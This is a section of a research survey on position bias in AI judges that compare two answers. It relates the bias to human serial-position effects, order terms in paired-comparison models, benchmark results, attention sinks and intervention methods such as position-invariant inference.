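### Lists on cards and lists read aloud

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. 905 people saw the list in the standard order, and 446 saw it in reverse. The table gives the share who chose each of five qualities.

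| Quality | Place in standard order | Place in reversed order | Chosen, standard order | Chosen, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st | 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5th | 9th | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 3rd | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 1st | 6.5% | 16.4% |

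Qualities near the top of the card had a clear advantage. Assignment to cards wasn't fully random, and those who saw the standard order were better educated, but Krosnick and Alwin think this probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Order made almost no difference when the same people then chose the three least important qualities.

Forgetting can't easily explain these results, because people had the card in front of them. Krosnick and Alwin propose two other causes. People think harder about the first options, and by the time they reach the later ones they are already occupied with reasons for the earlier ones. Many also "satisfice", taking the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best. Both causes should matter more for people who find the task harder, and primacy was stronger among those with less education and smaller vocabularies.

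Satisficing, like an undecided judge's default, should also matter most when several options seem about equally good. But a satisficer stops looking early, while an undecided judge may have compared every option.

The theory predicts the opposite effect when an interviewer reads the options aloud, because each new option interrupts thinking about the previous one and the interviewer usually pauses after the last. The 1984 experiment did not test this, but Duffy, in *Response Order Effects*, describes the same general pattern across surveys, with people favouring the top of a written list and the end of a spoken one. Older people show larger order effects, especially by telephone, which suggests that memory contributes when respondents have no card listing the options.

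It is unclear whether a judge's prompt is more like a survey card or a question read aloud. The prompt remains available until the verdict, as a card does, but a model with a causal mask processes it in one direction only, as a listener does with speech. We therefore can't tell from the analogy with surveys which slot to expect a judge to favour.

### Going last in a contest

In contests with a long series of performers, later ones tend to do better. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that scores rose with a performer's place in the order in both the Eurovision Song Contest and the World and European figure skating championships. The data covered 47 Eurovision contests from 1957 to 2003 and skating from 1994 to 2000, according to CBS News. In Eurovision, this happened both when juries scored each song immediately and when they scored all the songs at the end. Immediate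 scoring puts little burden on memory, so forgetting the early songs isn't needed to explain the effect.

*Order effects in the results of song contests* (2017) reviews competitions that drew the order by lot, so organisers could not save the best for last. Later performers still generally scored higher. In figure skating, the advantage can compound, because a draw decides the order of the first round and skaters who score better in that round perform later in the next.

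One cause of position bias in human raters may be how they use the scoring scale. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) finds that people avoid extreme scores at the beginning of a series, so an excellent early performance scores lower than it would later. Gymnastics coaches know this and put their best athlete last. An AI judge that scores answers one at a time could conceivably do something similar, but one that reads both answers before naming a winner gives no early scores that could be affected.

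### An order term for paired comparisons

Statisticians had a way to measure order effects in pairs long before AI judges existed. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item *i* a positive strength *π*ᵢ and makes its chance of beating *j* equal to *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added a factor for order, which also serves for home advantage in sport. Writing *g* for that factor, the chance that *i* wins when it comes first is:

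P(*i* beats *j*, *i* first) = *gπ*ᵢ / (*gπ*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

When *i* comes second, *g* multiplies *π*ⱼ instead. If *g* is 1, order has no effect. A value above 1 favours the first item, and a value below 1 favours the second. The logarithm of *g* plays the same role as the slot preference *β* in the OSCAR model.

The judge described earlier gives an answer a 90% chance of winning when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so the odds are 9 and 2/3. Their product, 6, is the square of the strength ratio *π*ᵢ / *π*ⱼ, so the ratio is about 2.45. Dividing the first odds by the second gives *g*² = 13.5, so *g* is about 3.67. Without any order effect, this answer would win 71% of the time, more than the 65% average of the two probabilities. With the order effect, the first of two equally strong answers would win 79% of the time.

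A single pair in a single order is not enough for this calculation, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove in *BayesJudge* (2026). Swapping the answers solves the problem, but Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, show that a set of different pairs can be enough too. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z and Z with X, with the first-named item in the first slot each time. On the log-odds scale, the three results are:

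(*s*ₓ − *s*ᵧ + *b*) + (*s*ᵧ − *s*_z + *b*) + (*s*_z − *s*ₓ + *b*) = 3*b*

The strengths *s* cancel, leaving only the order effect *b*, even though no pair appeared in both orders. Researchers could therefore estimate an order effect from ordinary human votes if they recorded which answer was in which slot. Cai and colleagues fitted a separate order term for each of 21 AI judges, using over 410,000 judgments, but their model of human votes has no order term.

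### People comparing two chatbot answers

Good figures on this are scarce. The clearest left-right difference comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which hired annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, usually with three to five people judging each pair. In their combined verdicts, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%, with no preference in the rest. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favoured the second answer by 18.5% to 14.8%.

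This looks like a mild recency effect that appears when answers are close, but the data can't confirm it because nobody swapped the order of the answers. The second answers may have been better, since stronger models may have written more of them. The annotators had also given each answer its own helpfulness score, and the second answer came out ahead there too, by 39.3% to 33.9%.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that a gap of five percentage points is small compared with the biases of 25% to 75% in the first reports on AI judges. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the early tests deliberately paired answers that were hard to tell apart. People might also show a larger order effect on such pairs.

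Only one of these studies, *PARIKSHA* (2024), reports a swap test on both people and a model. It compared answers in many languages and repeated a random 10% of the pairs with the options flipped. People and the AI judge were both over 90% consistent on average, and neither favoured one option overall. This is evidence against any general claim that models are more sensitive to order than people, but the study tested only one AI judge, and how often people or models change their choice after a swap depends on how close the answers are. When both answers contained invented facts, the model still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people.

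Other data sets cannot show whether people favour a slot, because of how researchers built them:

- *PerSo* (2026) compares the choices of 15 models and of human annotators between two speakers who try to persuade someone. The correct answer was in the second position in most of the items that people saw, so a human lean towards the second option could reflect accuracy.
- Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used 27,734 pairs from three collections of human preferences, but randomly reassigned the answers to A and B. That removed any trace of the order in which people had read them.

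Public votes could provide a much better estimate. By January 2024, the website described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had collected about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users who compared two models' answers. If the site assigned sides at random, the votes were independent, and users always picked a winner, the share of votes for the left side would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, small enough to detect even a very slight preference. No published breakdown of these votes by side appears to exist.

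### Could models inherit the bias?

The hypothesis that models inherit position bias from people dates from early work on ChatGPT. In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023), Wang, Cai and colleagues found that the model chose labels more often when they appeared earlier in a list. People also favour the top of a written list, and models may pick up this tendency because they learn from human text and then from human preferences. The bias could reach a judge through either stage of training, though neither route is straightforward.

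First, a model could learn a position bias from the way people write. Pretraining text contains many comparisons, which show the order in which the writer mentions the options but seldom the order in which the writer encountered them. If writers tend to name their preferred option first, a model could learn to associate first mention with winning. However, that association would reflect how writers present their preferences, not the bias that Krosnick and Alwin measured.

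The second route is through human ratings, and the standard training method largely closes it. Developers usually turn ratings into a reward model, which learns by minimising this loss:

*L* = −log *σ*(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected))

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and *σ* is the logistic function. The reward model reads one answer at a time, without its slot on the annotator's screen. If annotators favour the second slot and answers are assigned to slots at random, some labels will be wrong, but these errors won't favour any slot. If one system's answers usually appear second, the reward model may learn to score that system's style higher. It can also learn a bias about order within a single text, but it cannot directly learn that the second of two answers should win.

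A model trained to read both answers together and predict the human choice could learn any position bias in those choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues built such a model and reduced this risk by adding copies of the training pairs with the answer order swapped.

The wider evidence does not support inheritance as the main cause either. Models trained only on random nouns or numbers can develop primacy, so serial-position effects can arise without human writing. Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, yet some judges favour the first slot and others the second. Inheritance could still contribute if later training strengthened the inherited bias in some models and reversed it in others, but then later training would explain most of the bias.

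### Asch's experiment with three models

Solomon Asch's 1946 experiment on human impressions allows a more direct comparison. Asch described a person to participants with a list of adjectives, ordered either from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse. Early adjectives had more effect on the overall impression. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) adapted the experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 200 pairs described two job candidates with the same six adjectives, with the three positive ones first for one candidate and the three negative ones first for the other.

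In one version, the model saw both candidates and chose which to interview. In the other, it saw one candidate at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Hämäläinen then compared the two scores.

| Model | Together: chose positive-first | Together: chose negative-first | Separately: positive-first scored higher | Separately: negative-first scored higher | Separately: equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
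| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31.0% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Claude refused to choose in every joint comparison, usually because the two candidates had the same characteristics. GPT-4o showed primacy, as people do, when it saw the candidates together. All three models showed recency when they scored the candidates separately. With 200 pairs, these differences are too large to be chance. However, all the descriptions came from the same 18 pairs of adjectives, and some of the "negative" adjectives, such as "shrewd" and "restrained", are not really faults in a job candidate.

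These results are hard to explain if models simply absorbed the human effect, because the same model, given the same descriptions, leaned towards opposite ends depending on the format. Hämäläinen suggests that training to predict the next word may lead models to give more weight to nearby words, which would fit the separate scores but not GPT-4o's choices between candidates.

The experiment tests the order of words within a description, not the position of the description itself. Hämäläinen randomized which candidate had the positive adjectives first, so any preference for candidate A or B would mostly cancel out. Gemini's even split could therefore mean either that it had no preference or that it chose candidate A every time.

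### Similar curves, different causes

Most of the causes that psychologists propose for human order effects have no clear counterpart in a transformer. People lose early items from short-term memory, tire, or stop reading once they find something acceptable. A standard transformer processes every token of both answers before it writes anything, and it keeps the keys and values for the whole prompt until it has produced its verdict. The lost-in-the-middle experiments showed that a model can still use available text poorly, but the cause can't be that the text was lost or skipped.

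Rehearsal is the closest human parallel to the effect of a transformer's causal mask. Rundus and Atkinson's students kept repeating the first word while later ones appeared, and under a causal mask every later token can draw again on the first answer. In both cases, early material is processed more times. But the students chose which words to repeat and usually rehearsed about three at a time. The mask imposes no such limit, and its effect on early tokens follows from the order of the text, whether or not the model needs those tokens.

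Transformers and people also respond differently to interference. Filler after a list weakened the recency effect in Falcon Mamba, as it does in people, but longer filler improved GPT-J's recall. A U-shaped recall curve is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, especially since networks without attention can also produce one.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a shared mechanism isn't necessary. People and models may both show serial-position effects because both have to retrieve information from sequences, just as birds and aircraft both have wings because both have to fly. The small models that developed a U-shaped curve after training on two memory tasks support this view, since such models would resemble people without having learned anything from them.

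For a judge comparing only two answers, Hellström's theory offers a better version of this reply than list memory does. Hellström argues that blending a stimulus with a reference level helps people tell stimuli apart when their information about one of them is missing or noisy. A listener who remembers the first tune poorly can reasonably assume that it was closer to average. A judge that represents one answer less reliably than the other could learn to do the same, because this would make its verdicts more accurate overall.

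On this account, the judge should favour the answer it represents more reliably when both are good and the other answer when both are bad. The theory doesn't predict whether the first or second answer will be represented more reliably. In people, the memory of the first item has had longer to fade, but a transformer might represent either answer less reliably, depending on its training and the template.

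## Whether judges behave as serial-position effects predict

If serial-position effects cause position bias, judges with similar architectures should prefer the answer in the same position. That preference should also change with the length of the prompt, as primacy and recency do in other tasks. If primacy comes from attention sinks, the sinks must somehow benefit one answer more than the other.

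### Slot preference and model size

Wang and colleagues, who traced order effects to the causal mask and positional encoding, also tested nine judges on RewardBench, putting the better answer first in every pair and then second in every pair. The first slot's share of verdicts is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is first, and 100% minus its accuracy when the better answer is second. Qwen-1.5 4B, for example, was 29.5% accurate with the better answer first and 76.6% accurate with it second, so the first slot got 29.5% and 23.4% of verdicts, an average of 26.5%. The last column gives this average for RewardBench's reasoning pairs alone.

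| Judge | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second | First slot's share, all pairs | First slot's share, reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 36.3% | 66.2% | 35.1% | 43.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 29.5% | 76.6% | 26.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 50.9% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 74.2% | 74.8% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 79.6% | 69.5% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
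| Qwen-1.5 110B | 87.2% | 75.7% | 55.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 87.2% | 80.5% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 78.0% | 76.5% | 50.8% | 53.8% |

These models all date from 2024. The two smallest strongly preferred the second slot, while the largest Qwen models leaned towards the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend towards primacy and smaller ones towards recency.

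Larger models usually have more layers, so the trend could support the theory that depth strengthens primacy. But Llama-3 70B has more than twice as many layers as Llama-3 8B, and the first slot's share was almost the same for both. The two smallest Qwen models could also barely do the task. With the answers in random order, they were right 50.3% and 53.1% of the time. Their strong preference for the second slot may show only what a judge does when it can't tell which answer is better.

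The last column is harder to explain by architecture alone. All nine judges gave the first slot a larger share of the reasoning pairs than of the whole set, so they must have given it a smaller share of the other pairs. Qwen-1.5 32B favoured the first slot on reasoning and the second on everything else. The network was the same in both cases, so something about the answers or the task must have changed the direction of the bias.

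### The same judge on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested this more widely. Their main study covers 15 judges and well over 100,000 verdicts on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a benchmark of software design tasks. They later added seven open models. Random variation was small for most judges. The most capable models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time when given the same prompt three times at a temperature of 1.

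The next table shows eight of the judges. Consistency is the share of pairs that did not flip, and a positive direction score means a preference for the second slot.

| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Direction, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Direction, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
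| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.79 | +0.05 | 0.12 | +0.88 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.68 | −0.07 | 0.41 | +0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.81 | +0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

Llama-4-Scout was fairly consistent on MT-Bench, with almost no slot preference, but on DevBench it flipped on 88% of pairs, nearly always in favour of the second slot. Of the 21 judges with usable results on both benchmarks, seven switched which slot they favoured, although several had scores so close to zero that the switch may mean little.

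The two benchmarks used different prompt templates, and only one allowed ties, so the tasks may not fully explain the difference in results. Whatever the cause, architecture did not determine the direction of the bias, because Llama-4-Scout had the same architecture in both tests, yet its slot preference went from negligible in one to nearly total in the other.

The trend with size doesn't hold here either. On RewardBench, the small Qwen models were biased towards the second slot. In this study, Qwen2.5-7B was biased towards the first slot on both benchmarks, while Qwen2.5-72B was close to neutral on one and leaned towards the second slot on the other.

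The direction of bias is more consistent within model families. All four Claude judges in the study leaned towards the second slot on both benchmarks, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.01 on MT-Bench is practically neutral. The GPT models had no common direction. A shared lean within a family could come from a shared architecture, but models from one developer also share training data and methods. The Claude pattern also has an exception. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pieces of writing for *Writing-Zero*, it more often gave the first answer the higher score.

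### Newer judges

The more recent *BayesJudge* had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders, with ties allowed. The table counts the pairs for which order changed the verdict. "Mixed" pairs were judged a tie in only one order.

| Judge | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | Mixed | Estimated slot preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |
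| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |

In their model, the log-odds that the first of two equally good summaries beats the second are twice the estimated slot preference. Leaving ties aside, the first would win about 45% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, 24% with GPT-4o-mini and 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek's estimate is too close to zero to establish a preference. The three judges read the same summaries in the same template, so their large differences must come from the models.

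GPT-4o-mini's preference for the second slot conflicts with the results of Yagubyan, where the first slot won most often on 21 of 29 questions. But that earlier result is uncertain. The order of the answers was supposed to be random in each of the 50 trials per question, so a judge that always preferred the same answer would have chosen each slot about half the time. Yet the most common outcome accounted for about 87% of GPT-4o-mini's trials on average. Either the judge decided almost entirely by slot, or the records show which answer won rather than which slot, in which case they don't measure position bias.

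*MEDit-Bench*, by Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026), had a Gemini judge compare video edits by professional editors with edits by Gemini-3-pro. The judge preferred the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second. Averaged over the two orders, the first slot won 67.7% of verdicts. The Gemini judges that Shi and colleagues tested mostly leaned towards the second slot, but they were older models judging text.

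These results show that transformer judges don't always prefer the same slot. Architecture could still contribute to the bias, because judges differ in depth, residual connections and positional encoding. But those differences can't explain why one model's preference changes direction from task to task, unless the effect of a slot's extra influence on the verdict also depends on the answers.

### When both answers are poor

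If a judge gives extra weight to the first answer, this should help that answer when both answers are better than some neutral level of quality, *r*, and hurt it when both are worse, as in Hellström's theory of human comparisons.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary reported a shift of this kind in *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which covered choices between résumés and between colours. Models tended to favour the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when the options were worse. Extra weight on the first option predicts this shift. Extra weight on the last option would have produced the opposite shift, and a judge that defaults to one slot when undecided should not have shifted at all.

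The neutral level, *r*, could also explain why judges with the same imbalance prefer different slots. Suppose two judges give the first answer slightly more weight, and both compare two answers each worth 7 out of 10. A lenient judge with *r* at 5 would prefer the first slot, while a strict judge with *r* at 8 would prefer the second.

Taken at face value, the conflicting results for GPT-4o-mini fit this account. In Yagubyan's test, where the judges gave the answers average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, the first slot had the advantage. The second slot had the advantage in *BayesJudge*, which used summaries from a data set published in 2021, and so from much older systems. But this compares only two studies, which also used different templates, tasks and temperature settings.

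Other results fit serial-position effects less well. Between MT-Bench and DevBench, Llama-4-Scout and Claude 3 Haiku moved sharply towards the second slot, while GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B moved towards the first. Every judge saw the same answers on each benchmark. If they all gave the first answer more weight, a general fall in answer quality could have moved all four towards the second slot, but not in opposite directions. Explaining the split this way would also require that the judges disagreed about which benchmark had the better answers, or that some gave more weight to the second answer.

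The preference could also shift with quality if a judge accepts the first answer when it is good enough and otherwise turns to the next, like a survey respondent who settles for the first acceptable option. Under this rule, the preference should change abruptly at the threshold. With unequal weights, it should instead shrink steadily as quality approaches *r*, disappear there and then grow in the other direction.

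An experimenter could distinguish them by having a judge score answers one at a time, pairing answers with equal scores at every level from very poor to excellent, and running the swap test at each level. The comparisons of judges described above mix pairs of different absolute quality, so they can't show whether a change in direction follows this pattern.

### Prompt length and answer quality

Serial-position effects depend on where information lies in a text and how long the text is. A longer first answer moves the second further from the start of the text, and a longer second answer moves the first further from the verdict. If these distances drive position bias, answer length should help predict it.

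Shi and colleagues looked for such a relationship with stepwise regression, which adds and removes factors as long as this improves a statistical model's balance of accuracy and simplicity. They tested the average lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt, along with the judge, the task, the model that wrote the answer and the gap in quality between answers. The table shows how much the unexplained variation grows when each factor is removed from the final regression model, calculated from their combined results for both benchmarks.

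| Factor removed | Increase for consistency | Increase for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| Quality gap | 13.4% | 4.5% |
| Model that wrote the answer | 2.7% | not in the final model |
| Task | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| Answer length | not in the final model | 0.3% |

Answer length had almost no effect on the direction of the bias and too little effect on consistency to keep in the analysis. Which model was judging mattered most for both. The quality gap contributes more to consistency than the raw percentages suggest, because it is a single number while the judge factor has a separate term for each model.

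Part of that contribution follows from how the researchers measured the gap, however. They had no independent quality scores. They compared every answer with a fixed opponent's, calculated the win rate from the judges' own verdicts and took its distance from one half. A flipped verdict counted as half a win. If a share *f* of the pairs flips, the win rate can be at most (1 − *f*) + *f*/2, which is 1 − *f*/2, and the gap can be at most (1 − *f*)/2. Turning this round gives:

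*f* ≤ 1 − 2 × gap

A gap of 0.4 therefore allows a flip rate of at most 20%, whatever causes the flips. If a judge always chose the first slot, every answer would have a win rate of one half and the gap would be zero, even if some answers were far better than others. High consistency at large gaps is partly a result of how the gap is calculated, so the regression is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that judges flip because answers are close in quality.

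Stronger evidence for that comes from tests that set the quality gap between answers independently of the judge. In artificial tasks, for example, Llama-3.1-8B chose by slot when the two answers were equally good, but never when the better answer met five more requirements. The finding on length doesn't have this circularity, since length can be measured without the judge.

The regression used average lengths, so it could miss an effect of an individual answer's length. It also covered a narrow range of lengths, because answers to benchmark questions are short compared with the texts that most modern models can read.

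### How full the context window is

Primacy and recency change as a text fills a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) gave six models short passages surrounded by irrelevant text. Each passage came at the beginning, middle or end. One question about each passage needed only a stated fact, and another needed an inference. The whole input filled between 6% and 100% of the window.

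Passages in the middle of the input were at the greatest disadvantage when the input filled up to half of the context window. As inputs lengthened within that range, the beginning kept a fairly steady advantage over the middle, while the end's advantage grew. When inputs filled more than half of the window, the beginning's advantage fell sharply, and accuracy depended mostly on how near the passage was to the end. Veseli and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether models do worse on passages in the middle, since some studies tested inputs that filled far more of the window than others.

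If a pairwise judge tends to favour the answer it uses more, these results predict that longer answers will shift its preference from the first answer towards the second. Shi and colleagues found that length had almost no such effect, but their prompts may all have filled only a small share of the context window. A 1,000-token prompt fills about 12% of an 8,000-token window and less than 1% of a 128,000-token window. The smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested would be about 7,700 tokens in the larger window, so most pairwise judging by current models uses prompts below the range they tested.

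A second result is that the serial-position effect in reasoning came mostly from failures to find information. This counts more strongly than the first result against the idea that judges lose track of information in their prompts. The models answered the inference questions much better when they could also answer the matching factual question. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was 74% when it found the fact and 35% when it didn't. When a model had found the fact, position made much less difference, and for some models almost none.

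A judge comparing two short answers should seldom fail in this way, because the same models usually answered the factual questions correctly when no irrelevant text was added. Yet judges with short prompts often flip on 30% to 50% of difficult pairs, far more than we would expect if position bias came from failing to find what one of the answers says. Position bias probably arises when judges weigh or choose between answers, after they have found the relevant text.

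A reasonable objection is that spotting a subtle mistake in a proof is harder than finding a sentence about who is younger than whom, so a judge might do it less reliably in one slot even when the prompt is short. An experimenter could test this by planting a mistake in one answer, trying that answer in each slot, and asking the judge to quote the mistake. If the judge finds it equally often in both slots but still changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, retrieval does not explain the change.

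### Position or label in long lists

Adding options gives a clearer serial-position effect than adding length. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) had models choose one correct option from numbered lists of 5 to 160. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. With 80 options on HotpotQA, a question-answering data set, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini chose early options too often.

The number of options Llama had to compare mattered more than the length of the prompt, which could not account for the loss. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text left Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA about one percentage point higher on average. On a medical diagnosis task, the added text lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points on average, but the drop did not grow steadily with the amount of text.

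The numbering creates the same ambiguity as the letters in a judge's prompt. A model that picks option 1 too often may prefer either early options or the number 1. Lin and colleagues separated the two by reversing the numbers, so that low numbers came late in the list. The models still tended to choose early options, so their preference followed the order of the options more than the labels.

An equivalent test for a judge would label the first answer "B" and the second "A". A judge that prefers a slot would keep choosing the same slot, while one that prefers a label would switch slots. The forced-verdict experiments with Qwen3 judges did not include this condition. The reversed-list tests make it more plausible that those judges preferred the slot, but those tests used different models and many more options.

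In another experiment, the researchers first found the wrong option that Llama-3.1-8B rated highest, then inserted the correct option at different points in the list. The later the correct option came, the less likely the model was to switch to it. They interpret this as an early preference that is hard for later options to overturn. But the model scored the options after reading the entire list, so the result is also consistent with the model simply giving late options less weight.

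Either way, the pattern is mostly primacy, not the U-shaped curve of the lost-in-the-middle experiments. If models that use the end of a text well also tended to choose what they found there, the last options should have done clearly better than those in the middle, but the researchers mention only minor effects at the edges. Serial position seems to affect retrieving information from a list differently from choosing an item in it, even when a model reads both kinds of list in the same way.

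Attention did not predict the choices either. Phi-4-mini gave much more attention to late options, and Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly, but both chose early ones. The early preference also grew stronger as the list got longer, so it may be much weaker with two options than with 80. Measuring a judge's attention to each slot is therefore no substitute for measuring its preference.

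### How attention sinks arise

Attention sinks are a possible source of primacy because they usually form on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) described them in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they ran models on very long texts and kept only recent tokens in memory, the models' predictions collapsed once the first few tokens were dropped. Also keeping the first four tokens largely restored the predictions. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, so the tokens' position mattered more than their meaning.

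Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights and often pick out different information. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to the current one. The head can then avoid adding unwanted content by putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token suits this purpose because the causal mask lets every other token attend to it.

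Researchers disagree about whether the mask alone forces sinks or models learn them. Wu and colleagues linked sinks to their theorem that influence builds up on the first token as layers accumulate. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that sinks appeared during training. Sinks did not appear in models of up to one billion parameters when the researchers replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one.

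The disagreement is partly due to two different quantities: the attention a token receives in each layer and the influence it accumulates across layers. In an untrained network, the thousandth token gives the first about 0.1% of its attention in each layer, the same as every other token it can see. The first token is therefore not a sink in the sense of a token with unusually high attention. Its influence still grows over many layers because information can only move from earlier tokens to later ones. The mask thus explains why the first token accumulates influence and why it is a convenient place for a sink, but heads only learn to put most of their weight there through training.

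### Whether a sink can favour an answer

The first token in a judge's prompt, the attention sink, belongs to the instructions or to a marker before them. Under the causal mask it can attend only to itself, so it contains no information about either answer, and its key and value in every layer stay the same when the answers swap places. The keys and values of all other tokens before the first answer also stay the same.

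It can't tilt a head's attention from one answer to the other either. The ratio between the weights on two tokens, *a* and *b*, is:

*w*(*i*, *a*) / *w*(*i*, *b*) = exp(*s*(*i*, *a*) − *s*(*i*, *b*))

The sink's score cancels out of the ratio between the answers' weights. Suppose a head at the final token divides its attention between the answers 3 to 2. If the sink takes half the total weight, the answers get 30% and 20%. If it takes 90%, they get 6% and 4%. The sink reduces the weight on both answers but doesn't change which one gets more.

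Sinks could still affect the verdict indirectly, by reducing some heads' output more than others'. Suppose one head reads mainly from the first answer and puts 50% of its weight on the sink, while another reads mainly from the second answer and puts 90% there. Less information from the second answer then reaches the verdict. But this requires heads that already treat the two slots differently. The sink would be the mechanism for a preference that originates elsewhere, probably in training.

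A similar difference could arise while the model reads the answers. When a head that compares answers processes the first one, it has nothing to compare it with, so it may send most of its weight to the sink. When it processes the second, it can attend to the first. Only the second answer's representation would then contain the results of a comparison. The causal mask would create this difference, and the sink would only absorb the attention that has no other use.

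A sink could also form later in the prompt, for example on the marker between the answers. That token can attend to the first answer but not the second, so unlike the prompt's first token, it could carry information about one answer and would change if the answers were swapped. This is worth checking in judges because Chowdhury found that a trained model had sharp peaks of influence at the boundaries between documents, although influence and attention are different measures.

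The best evidence that sinks support primacy comes from Salvatore and colleagues' list-recall experiments, in which disrupting layers with strong sinks did the most damage to recall of the first item. That item was at or near the start of the text, where sinks usually form. But a judge's first answer comes after the instructions and often the question, which may be hundreds of tokens long. A mechanism that favours the very beginning of a text would mostly favour the instructions, which are the same for both answers.

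## What happens when the judge's internals are changed

Most of the evidence so far comes from observing models' verdicts, attention patterns or activations and looking for things that vary together. An intervention tests a suspected cause more directly, because the researcher changes only one part of the model and checks whether the verdict changes.

### Correlation and intervention

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows that a strong correlation can mislead. The paper studies social bias, such as a model calling one social group more trustworthy than another. Some methods give each attention head a bias score and switch off the heads that score highest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these scores correlated at −0.95 with scores for reply length, so the heads appeared to track length. Alam then asked the same questions with prompts that called for long or short replies. Among the short replies,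 length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' activity. The apparent link to length had come from differences between prompts.

Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, tests whether a behaviour depends on that component. Steering, which adds something to the model's activations, tests whether that addition is enough to produce the behaviour. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered judges that score one answer at a time. They studied seven biases, such as a preference for answers from a prestigious source, but none that concerned slots. For each bias, they found a direction in the activations. Steering along it reproduced biased scores on neutral inputs, and steering the opposite way restored normal scores on biased inputs. Steering by the same amount in random directions had roughly a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that these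 directions are sufficient to control the scores, but they do not conclude that judges normally become biased through them.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three easily confused claims: that a judge's activations contain some information, that a component affects the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. Probes that predict flips support only the first claim. Interventions can establish the second, but the third is harder to prove than the other two.

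### Position-invariant inference

Wang and colleagues, who traced order effects to the causal mask and positional encoding, designed a method called position-invariant inference, or PINE, that changes both. It requires no training. For a prompt with two answers, *a* and *b*, it works like this in every layer and attention head:

1. Tokens in *a* can attend to *b*, and tokens in *b* can attend to *a*. Within each answer, tokens still attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the order of the words still matters.
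2. When a token in *a* computes its attention, the positional encoding treats *b* as the earlier answer and *a* as the later one. For a token in *b*, the roles are reversed.
3. A token after both answers, such as one in the verdict, needs a position for each. PINE measures how well the token's query matches the keys in each answer, ignoring positional encoding, and puts the better match nearer.

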